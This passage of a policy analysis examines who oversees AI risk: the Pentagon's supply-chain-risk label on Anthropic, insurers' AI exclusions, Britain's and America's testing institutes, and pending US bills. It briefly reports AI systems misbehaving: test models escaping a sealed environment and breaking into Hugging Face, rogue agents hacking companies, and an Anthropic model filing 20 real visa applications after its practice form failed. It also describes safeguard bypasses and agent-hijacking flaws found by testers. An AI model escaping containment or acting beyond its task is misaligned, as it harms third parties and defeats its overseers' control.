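### The supply-chain-risk label

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger and the second that it is indispensable.

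Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial activity with it. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). Some consumers then deleted ChatGPT in protest.

Hegseth formally applied the label on 3 March. One of the laws he used was written to keep an adversary from sabotaging or spying on national security systems. Michael justified the label by arguing that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the company had become hostile in the press.

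An ordinary customer that leaves takes only its own business, but Anthropic told the court that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The Pentagon's agreement was worth at most $100 million a year to the company, so even a $2 billion loss would be at least 20 times the agreement's annual value.

Anthropic went to court on 9 March in two places, because Hegseth had relied on two different laws.

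| | Federal court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| First ruling | 26 March: blocked the measures for the time being | 8 April: refused to suspend the label |
| Main ruling | 27 August: the measures were illegal | 25 September: the label was lawful, by two votes to one |
| Why the Pentagon acted, in the court's view | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |

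The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* compares the two early rulings. The Washington judges weighed limited financial harm to one company against judicial interference with military technology during a war.

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech and had given it no fair chance to respond. The government's lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so their case depended on whether the Pentagon could trust Anthropic. Lin's ruling also cites an email that Michael sent Anthropic the day after the label took effect. He wrote that he thought the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which seems inconsistent with suspecting the company of sabotage.

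The appeals court accepted the Pentagon's reasons. It found that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped government users from doing their work (Stanciuc 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Her concern is valid because testing cannot rule out rare failures, but it applies to OpenAI's models too, so it is a better reason to be careful with every AI supplier than to exclude one.

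The label was still in dispute in late 2026. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the request, given its record in similar cases.

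The Pentagon is free to stop buying from Anthropic whatever the courts decide, as Lin accepted. In September, the Pentagon expected to have moved all its classified AI work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). That was about seven months after the dispute broke out, which suggests that even a very powerful customer can take months to leave.

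The decision may also spread to other customers. Anthropic argued in February that the label could legally restrict only the use of Claude in Pentagon work. But after the September ruling, *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, written by lawyers for Law360, suggested that contractors consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely. For a contractor with a large military business and a small Claude subscription, dropping them may be the easiest way to avoid trouble.

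Other AI developers will have noticed the penalty. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the ruling would expose American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If a developer sees a 10% chance of losing $2 billion by insisting on a similar limit, its expected loss is $200 million, as much as Anthropic's two-year agreement was worth.

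### Harm to people outside the contract

The Pentagon's tests showed whether Claude did what the Pentagon wanted. They were not meant to protect Americans whom the government might use Claude to watch. Anthropic, the supplier, asked for that protection in this dispute, and the Pentagon wanted it removed.

The two sets of interests do overlap. An autonomous weapon that picks the wrong target can kill the army's own soldiers as well as civilians, so a sensible military will care about reliability. Surveillance is different, because a system that monitors millions of people may work perfectly for the agency that runs it.

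Unlike a bank, a government department also answers to voters, and defenders of the Pentagon's position rely heavily on this. But neither voters nor Anthropic could see how the military used AI in classified work, and each voter has little reason to try to find out. Anthropic's two limits were contract terms that nothing in the software enforced, so if the Pentagon had broken them, the company would probably have needed a leak to find out.

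Banks similarly overlook losses to other people, on a smaller scale. Suppose an AI system wrongly rejects 1,000 good loan applicants a year. The bank loses $200 in profit on each, or $200,000 in total, while each applicant loses $3,000, or $3 million in total. If better testing would prevent these mistakes for $500,000 a year, the bank won't pay for it, even though it would save the bank and the applicants a combined $3.2 million.

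Liability can change the bank's decision. If rejected applicants could sue and the bank expected to pay a fifth of their losses, its own loss would rise to $800,000 and the testing would be worth buying. If it expected to pay a tenth, it would break even on the testing. Liability would also give the bank a reason to demand an indemnity from the developer, which would give the developer a reason to fix the system.

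But applicants have to discover that a faulty system rejected them, and most never will. Liability also works badly for catastrophes. If a supplier with $10 billion in assets indemnifies a customer for $100 billion of damage, it can pay only a tenth of that unless an insurer backs the indemnity.

### When smaller users benefit

Consumers and small businesses can't negotiate like JPMorgan, but they may use the same products. If a bank makes a supplier fix a security hole in software that all the supplier's customers use, the small customers get the fix without asking. They free-ride on the bank, which has no reason to mind.

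Whether this happens depends on what the large customer asks for. Opet's letter asks for secure default settings, which would protect every customer. But he also praised self-hosting, in which a customer runs the software on its own machines, and confidential computing, which shields data while a computer is processing it. A supplier can limit these to customers that pay for them.

| What the large customer obtains | Do smaller users benefit? |
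|---|---|
| A fix to shared software | Yes |
| Safer default settings | Yes, if they apply to every account |
| Its own servers or encryption keys | No |
| Compensation or early notice of incidents | No, unless their contracts include the same terms |
| A separate version of the model | Not directly, though the developer may reuse what it learns |

Suppose a flaw threatens one bank with an expected loss of $2 million and 100,000 small customers with expected losses of $50 each, or $5 million among them. Fixing the flaw for everyone would cost the supplier $1 million, while moving the bank to separate servers would cost $300,000. If only the bank has noticed the flaw, the supplier saves $700,000 by protecting the bank alone.

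The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. In 2025, Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to make the model usable for the agency's work. This made sense, since disease researchers need answers that a developer may not want to give everyone, but the fix was more or less private and did not help a university laboratory with the same problem.

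Separate versions can also protect smaller users from what a large customer wants. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can step in when they detect harmful activity, while Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see. Because the Pentagon had its own version, Anthropic could loosen the rules for the military without loosening them for the public.

Contract terms are the least likely to spread to other customers, because companies usually keep them confidential. If a bank's contract requires a service to tell it about a break-in within 24 hours, the bank can change its passwords the next day. A small shop that uses the same service may not hear for weeks, and it has no way of knowing that the bank got better terms.

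## Insurers: pricing AI risk or refusing to cover it

A small shop can't negotiate the contract terms that a bank can, but it may share an insurer with thousands of other shops. If an AI product fails all of them, the insurer pays all their claims, so it has a strong reason to find the fault early. Liability insurance covers harm that a policyholder does to others, so it also gives the insurer a reason to care about those people, provided they can sue and win. An insurer can inspect its customers, set conditions for coverage and charge riskier customers more.

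Suppose a company's AI agent gives financial advice, and each year there is a 2% chance of a $5 million claim. The company pays the first $250,000 and its insurer pays the rest. A safeguard costing $30,000 a year would halve the risk, preventing $50,000 a year in expected losses. Only $2,500 of that saving would go to the company, so it wouldn't buy the safeguard. Economists call it moral hazard when people take less care because somebody else will pay.

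The insurer would save the other $47,500. If the company installs the safeguard, the insurer could take $40,000 off the premium and spend $5,000 checking that the safeguard works. The insurer would then be $2,500 better off and the company $12,500 better off.

The check is essential. Bauer (2026), in *Insuring the Fallback*, models a firm that relies on AI and whose staff may or may not still be skilled enough to catch its mistakes. Clients can't tell, but a firm with skilled staff expects to pay damages less often, so a promise to pay them is evidence of skill. The amount of money that can serve as evidence in this way is at most

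W + (1 + λ) × q × K

where W is the firm's own capital, K is the most the insurer can pay, q is the chance that the insurer's audit reveals how skilled the staff are, and λ is the insurer's mark-up. With $1 million of its own, $10 million of cover and a 20% mark-up, the firm gets $7 million of credibility if the audit works half the time, but only $1 million if the insurer never looks. This is theory without data, but it is a good reason not to be reassured by the size of a supplier's insurance policy alone.

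### From silent cover to exclusions

Most business policies didn't mention AI until recently, so they covered many AI losses by default, which insurers call silent cover. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI liabilities from corporate policies, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*.

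Berkley's exclusion was especially broad. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the exclusion bars any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A business could therefore lose cover because a plaintiff's lawyer mentioned AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm. AIG told regulators that claims would probably increase, but said it had no current plans to use its exclusion.

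Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three optional AI exclusions that Verisk introduced in January 2026. Verisk's Insurance Services Office drafts the standard wording that most American liability insurers build on.

| Form | Harm from generative AI that the policy no longer covers |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation |
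| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for products and completed work |

Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, notes that the first form defines generative AI broadly, to include any model that is trained on data and can create content or responses, such as text, images or code.

Nobody seems to have a full count of the policies that now contain an AI exclusion. CSIS found that more than 60 insurance groups had filed to use one, and that by April state regulators had approved over 80% of requests. But a filing only gives an insurer the option of adding the exclusion, and in July a Verisk vice president who helped write the forms didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reported 2,369 exclusion records in force in August.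 Even if each record is a separate policy, that is very few for a country with about six million employers, though the data may cover only part of the market. In September most insurers' policy wording still didn't mention AI, according to Rosanes's *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (2026).

By late 2026 American insurers could easily exclude AI, but most apparently hadn't yet. Some may never do so, because customers can switch to a rival with fewer exclusions. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are writing AI cover into their policies explicitly.

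Silent cover isn't very dependable either. In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that models it was testing had escaped a sealed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. CSIS warns that a cyber policy that defines a "user" as an employee or contractor may not cover what a rogue agent does.

An insurer that excludes AI has no reason to monitor it. The customer then bears the whole loss, which might make it more careful. In the example above, an uninsured company would save the full $50,000 by installing the $30,000 safeguard, so it would need no discount. But it would have to know that it was uninsured, estimate the risk correctly, and have enough money to pay the claim. A company with only $1 million would save just $10,000, because bankruptcy would spare it the rest of the claim.

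### A thousand claims from one fault

Insurers' most serious reason for caution is that many customers use the same few models. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about ten a year, and it will get more than 20 in a year less than once every 500 years. If all the clients use one model, and the only danger is a fault that hits them all together, the average cost is still $10 million a year, but it comes as a $1 billion loss once a century on average.

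| | Independent claims | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Money the insurer needs available | $20 million | $1 billion |
| Yearly cost of the extra capital, at 5% | $0.5 million | $49.5 million |
| Premium per client, before other costs | $10,500 | $59,500 |

The clients are no riskier in the second case, but insuring them costs almost six times as much. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers couldn't afford 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once from an AI provider's mistake. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together have over 80% of the market for supplying such models to businesses.

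Insurers also have little to base a price on. CSIS lists losses from false AI output and related failures that range from 812 Canadian dollars, for an airline chatbot's invented refund policy, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Customers know much more about their own use of AI than insurers do, so the riskiest customers may be the most eager to buy cover. In a survey by the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at the Lloyd's of London market, respondents admitted collecting little data on how customers use AI.

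Insurers may be exaggerating the risk somewhat. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, spoke in October of "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Doyle has an interest in narrow exclusions because brokers want policies they can sell, but insurers also have an interest in describing a risk they want to drop as unmanageable.

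Trout and colleagues suggest a compromise in which insurers exclude only losses that start with a fault in the underlying model. This would remove much of the correlated risk and leave insurers with a stake in how each customer uses AI. But the insurers of thousands of businesses would have no stake in whether the model was safe. They would also need detailed logs to tell a faulty model from a badly configured one.

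### Policies that come with tests

A few firms sell insurance for AI, and some of them test the product before insuring it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) requires certification against AIUC-1, its own standard for AI agents, as a condition of cover. According to Fortune (2025), its founders include an early Anthropic employee and a former chief operating officer of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

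AIUC-1 requires specific safeguards and passing scores on tests that outside evaluators repeat every quarter. To limit invented answers, for example, a company must show users citations and use filters that check whether sources support an answer. The older international standard ISO 42001 doesn't mention invented answers. But AIUC-1 sets no requirements for the companies that develop the underlying models.

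AIUC offers up to $50 million of cover per customer. Munich Re's aiSure, on sale since 2018, works more like a guarantee. The insurer and customer agree on an accuracy or error rate for a particular system, and the policy pays if the system does worse. Armilla, backed by insurers at Lloyd's, offers up to $25 million of cover for poor performance, invented answers and breaches of regulations. In November Cowbell announced a policy for American businesses that use AI agents (Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs*).

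These claims come from firms with something to sell. AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard and sells the insurance, and its staff led the work on *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which rates AIUC-1 as the only one of four standards to require minimum test scores. The paper discloses this conflict of interest. It also says that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in silent cover, but PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* notes that some in the industry consider such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products.

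AIUC's double role may also be an advantage, if it shares in the losses. A firm that sells only certificates earns its fee even when the product later fails. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil makes a similar criticism of plans to let developers choose and pay their own licensed verifiers, comparing the verifiers to the credit rating agencies that banks shopped among before the 2008 financial crisis. A CSIS report favours licensed verifiers, but Fathom, the group that developed the idea, paid for the report. An insurer with $50 million at risk has a better reason to be strict. That incentive is weaker for an agency like Armilla, because other insurers ultimately pay the claims on the policies it sells.

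Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two scholars of insurance law, argued in May 2026 that existing policies already pay some AI claims. They expect specialised AI cover to develop by itself, as it did for cyberattacks.

### Whether insurers make anything safer

Cyber insurance became a large business, but it is a discouraging example of private regulation. In a 2025 study described by CSIS, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. Insurers may also have helped finance the criminals by reimbursing ransoms.

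Competition explains much of this. If one insurer demands a safeguard and an inspection, a rival can offer a policy with neither, and customers who dislike paperwork will switch. Insurers also free-ride on one another's research into which safeguards work. Trout and colleagues accept most of this criticism. They argue that insurers could have softened the surge of ransomware attacks in 2020 and 2021 by making customers adopt multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) much earlier.

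Insurers did better with anaesthesia. After premiums rose in the 1970s, malpractice insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists pooled confidential claims to learn what was going wrong. Anaesthetists who adopted the resulting practices got 15–25% off their premiums. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. The share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage also fell, from 56% to 32%. Equipment improved in those decades too, so the insurers can't take all the credit.

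American car insurers fund an institute that crash-tests vehicles and publishes their safety ratings. The risk of serious injury in a rollover was 27% lower in cars from 2010–2016 than in those from 1995–1999. Trout and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to design changes that the ratings prompted.

Insurers seem to reduce risk when they pool what they know, as they did in both successful cases. AI insurers could do the same, since a report that a chatbot invented a medical code is of little use to an attacker, unlike a report of an unpatched security hole. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers will share data voluntarily, and want regulators to require standardised reports of AI incidents. AI also changes much faster than anaesthesia did, and customers may have replaced a model by the time insurers have studied a year's claims. Insurers therefore have good reason to test current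 systems instead of waiting for claims.

### Losses too large for any insurer

Even a diligent insurer has too little at stake in a catastrophe. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks. Suppose a developer with that much cover and $20 billion in assets has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, and that a safeguard costing $50 million a year would halve that risk.

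| Who benefits from the safeguard | Most they could lose | Expected yearly saving |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer | $300 million | $150,000 |
| The developer | $20 billion | $10 million |
| Society as a whole | $1 trillion | $500 million |

The safeguard's benefit to society is ten times its cost, but it would save the developer and insurer together only about a fifth of that cost. No premium discount can fix this, because the insurer would lose no more in a trillion-dollar catastrophe than in a $300 million accident.

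One answer is to make developers buy more cover. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wants governments to require liability insurance, as they do for nuclear power. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) also argues for clear liability and compulsory insurance, though not as a full substitute for regulation. If the developer had to carry $15 billion of cover, the safeguard would save its insurers $7.5 million a year. That is still far less than $50 million, but it would pay for a serious inspection. Insurers could also stop a reckless developer by refusing to cover it. But they might refuse careful developers too. Kalinich says the industry doesn't yet have enough capacity for the leading AI companies.

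The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 divides the cost of an American nuclear accident into three layers. Private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion, and the government backs both. If five AI developers shared a $13 billion layer equally, each could owe up to $2.6 billion for a rival's accident. That would give them a strong reason to inspect one another, and they have the expertise to do it. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear operators set up peer inspections with premium discounts for good results, and serious incidents declined sharply. But AI developers might agree on lax standards, so outsiders would still need to see the inspections.

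CSIS objects that a reactor accident happens in one known place, while a faulty model could cause losses at thousands of businesses with no common regulator. This makes it hard to define which losses the government should cover. The comparison works better for AI developers, because they are few and easy to identify.

A government guarantee can also make developers less careful if they get it free. Trout and colleagues regard the American backstop for terrorism insurance as a subsidy and cite evidence that it created moral hazard. They suggest a government could charge for AI cover and require safety measures in return.

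Somebody would still have to judge whether those measures worked, and private insurers may lack the access to do so. The insurance broker Gallagher Re complained in June that when developers restrict their most capable models, underwriters can't evaluate them and can only "price uncertainty rather than risk". Governments can run classified tests of whether a model would help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Trout and colleagues propose giving insurers summary scores from those tests, so that a developer with a dangerous model would pay more for cover.

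## Government institutes: Britain's AISI and America's CAISI

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test advanced AI models on behalf of people who lack the skill and access to do it themselves. They resemble Diamond's delegated monitor, and taxation solves the problem of collecting a fee from the people they serve.

| | AISI | CAISI |
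|---|---|---|
| Origin | AI Safety Institute, launched in November 2023 | US AI Safety Institute, announced in November 2023 |
| New name in 2025 | AI Security Institute (February) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (June) |
| Parent body | The science department | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department |
| Budget | About £66 million a year in 2025 | Up to $10 million in 2024 |
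| Access to unreleased models | Mostly by voluntary agreement | Mostly by voluntary agreement |
| Power to block a release | None | None |

AISI had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. At $250,000 a person, $10 million would pay for 40 people, with nothing left for computers. CAISI has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026), though many people still use the older name.

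### Less than three minutes of each resident's time

Britain has about 69 million residents, so £66 million a year comes to 96 pence each, or roughly $1.28. At the $30 an hour used earlier, that equals about two and a half minutes of a resident's time. If every resident instead spent one hour a year reading about AI safety, their time would be worth $2.1 billion, enough to run the institute for 23 years. They would also learn much less than the institute does, because reading wouldn't give them access to unreleased models.

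HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute in October, without specifying how many years the money must cover. The increase is £1.74 per resident, which is worth less than five minutes of a resident's time.

At the American value of $13 million per life, the institute needs to prevent only about seven deaths a year to justify its £66 million, which means lowering each resident's annual risk of death by 1 in 10 million. British officials value a life at considerably less, but even at a fifth of the American figure, preventing 34 deaths a year would be enough. Nobody knows whether the institute prevents that many.

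The American budget of 2024 came to about 3 cents per resident, or three and a half seconds.

### What the testers found

The two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, each before its release. They published reports on both in late 2024, comparing each model with earlier ones on biology, cyberattacks and software development. AISI also found that testers could routinely get round Claude's safeguards.

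The institutes' work in 2025 led AI companies to fix weaknesses in their systems. In September, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined these flaws with another weakness could have taken control of the agent about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and Anthropic restructured some of its safeguards after similar tests.

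This is the best evidence that the institutes are useful, since ordinary users could hardly have found these flaws. However, it comes from the companies, which had much more reason to describe problems they had solved than problems they hadn't.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on tests of more than 30 models.

| Measure | Earlier result | Result by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
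| Apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks completed | About 10% (early 2024) | 50% |
| Hour-long software tasks completed | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% |
| Success in simplified tests of skills needed for self-replication | 5% (2023) | 60% |
| Expert time needed to defeat safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |

The difference between the two models in the last row, which were released six months apart, shows that developers can make their safeguards much stronger when they try. AISI's testers still defeated the safeguards of every system they examined.

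More recently, the AI Security Institute compared models that anyone can download with closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. In cybersecurity, the downloadable GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. A government that learns of a dangerous ability when a closed model comes out may have only about half a year to prepare before anyone can download a model with the same ability. Testing closed models before release adds at most a few weeks or months.

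In October, CAISI also published a test called DualChem with the company Scale AI. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Scale ran about 30 advanced models on it. They got roughly half the answers right, and the best got about 67%. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. Scale's policy head, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the questions are kept from developers so that models can't learn them in advance. But Meta, which develops AI models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025, so CAISI needs good rules on who sees the questions.

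### Published results and private ones

The institutes give developers the details of each flaw, but publish only general trends, reports on some named models and a few accounts of repairs. Keeping the details secret is reasonable at first, because publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. But secrecy also protects developers that don't fix their flaws. The institutes could publish how many serious flaws they reported to each company and how long each took to fix them, without explaining how the flaws worked.

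The American government has kept even its general approach private. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order for voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call. The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework for these reviews. The framework covers hacking ability and came weeks after rogue agents had broken into companies, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officials did not disclose the document, the measures it uses or when companies would start using it, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished in September.

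Secret test questions are easy to defend, but a secret framework is harder to defend because outsiders who can't see it can't tell whether a model that passed had to meet a demanding standard, or any standard.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model has a serious flaw, and an institute's tests would find it 60% of the time. If the tests find nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to 9%, whereas the same result from worthless tests would leave it at 20%. A citizen who reads only that testers found no serious problem can't tell which kind of test was run, so a government test can be a credence good too.

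The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) asserts that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they select. That overlooks both institutes, but it fairly describes most of what the public can read. The federation proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators so that they would not depend on the companies they test.

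### Weak points of a public monitor

A developer can decline voluntary tests, give testers too little time or hold back a model it is worried about. Developers with the most to hide have the most reason to refuse. Defenders of the voluntary system argue that cooperation gets testers deeper and faster access than a legal minimum would. They have some evidence, since OpenAI let AISI work with versions of its models that lacked the usual safeguards. But a company can later withdraw such access.

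Tests before release can also come too late. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them. An inspector who arrived shortly before a release would have been too late to prevent the filings.

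Governments can also change what their institutes monitor. AISI is a directorate of a ministry, so a minister can redirect it without a new law. When Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, the institute stopped covering bias and freedom of speech. The government responded that the institute's main work would not change. That seems to have been largely true for catastrophic risks, but it does not help someone worried about unfair hiring systems.

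The American changes were more political. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the 2025 renaming as a move away from regulation. In September 2026, Trump announced that he would officially rename AI "superintelligence" while supporting self-regulation by the industry, as IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reported. CAISI was then renamed. The technical work has evidently been more stable than the name. Scale and the institute announced their partnership in February 2025 and published its first test 20 months later, after the institute had been renamed twice.

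Staff move between the institutes and AI developers. Jade Leung worked at OpenAI before she joined AISI, and the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) records her promotion in September. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, went to work for Anthropic in 2025. A ban on hiring from the industry would probably do more harm than good, because an institute without such staff would struggle to test the industry's models. But a tester who hopes to work for a developer has reason to avoid annoying it. Governments could reduce this problem by paying testers more and making them wait before they join a company whose models they tested.

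Governments also want favours from the companies. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from AISI, will get £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The credits cost the companies less than their face value and may be very useful to the lab. They also give ministers something to lose if AISI publishes a result that embarrasses either company.

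Citizens have little reason to watch for any of this. If AISI became useless, each British resident would waste 96 pence a year in taxes, which is too little for anyone to spend an evening preventing. A resident could lose far more from a missed danger, but then faces the letter-writer's problem again. Unlike Diamond's banker, who loses money on a bad loan, a civil servant doesn't lose any salary when a model turns out to be dangerous.

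Members of parliamentary committees, reporters and foreign testers are among the few people well placed to check the institutes. When two governments test the same model, someone is more likely to notice a careless report by either one. AISI can also get the attention of powerful people in a way that an ordinary letter-writer can't. The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November, and his office published the letter the next day.

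### The Super Intelligence Force and incident reports

In early October 2026, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Its first case was Anthropic's visa applications, and it responded that AI companies must disclose such incidents immediately and repair the harm.

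It called this a national security obligation. But *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) found that the statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement. Anthropic had itself reported the incident, about two months after most of the applications, and a developer that reported nothing would have attracted no attention.

The Super Intelligence Force held its first official meeting on 15 October 2026 and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the force discussed no new laws or rules but commissioned a study of AI risks that will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. The day after the meeting, NIST and two security agencies published voluntary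 practices for handling incidents during model training.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who defended the supply-chain-risk label against Anthropic in court, is building the reporting system, which is supposed to give officials early warning of breaches, hacks and similar problems. Anthropic would therefore have to report its mistakes to one of its main opponents in a lawsuit. Other developers may also hesitate to report mistakes to a department that is their customer and could punish them.

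Suppose that reporting an incident would cost a company $20 million in legal trouble and lost business. If it stays silent, there is a 10% chance that somebody finds out, which would cost it $100 million. Silence has an expected cost of only $10 million, so a selfish company keeps quiet. The government can change this in three ways:

- Reduce the cost of reporting to $5 million by promising lenient treatment.
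- Raise the cost of being caught to more than $200 million.
- Raise the chance of discovery above 20%, for instance by putting inspectors in the building.

According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, the force urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. This leniency should produce more reports, but it also reduces the consequences for companies that cause incidents. Limiting it to prompt reports of honest mistakes would preserve more of the incentive to take care.

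The force has also set a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. If developers choose and pay the auditors, they may pick lenient ones, as with the verifiers that Gabriel Weil criticised.

### Three bills, three kinds of power

Three proposals before Congress would give a public monitor legal power, but none had become law by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

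| Bill | Main sponsor | Main power | Who tests the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Evaluation, with power to block | Independent organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Approval before release | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Evaluators inside companies, with power to block | Government staff |

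The FRONTIER Act requires the least of developers, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Trahan has revised the bill since July. The earlier text defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have had to publish a safety framework and an independent audit every year. A threshold based on computing power is easy to check, but it misses a dangerous model trained efficiently enough to fall below it.

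The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A monitor with that mandate would look for weapons and major cyberattacks, but would have no reason to look for Grok's images or Meta's rules on flirting with children.

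The MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Unlike a power to block releases, this rule would hold a model back even if the regulator were slow. If a review took ten weeks and a developer wanted to release its model in six, the developer would have to wait for approval, whereas under a power to block it could release the model on schedule unless an official acted.

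Prior approval is safer if a release can't be undone. It also exposes the regulator to one-sided pressure, because a developer losing $50 million a week will complain loudly, while the people whom a delay protects don't know who they are. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect make the administration's current approach official. If so, American developers are already less free to refuse a "voluntary" review than the word suggests. Under a law, they would at least know what they have to do and have something to appeal to.

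The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models both before internal use and before release. Such an evaluator might have learned of the visa applications in May, after the first one. Placing evaluators there would also address developers' freedom to refuse access.

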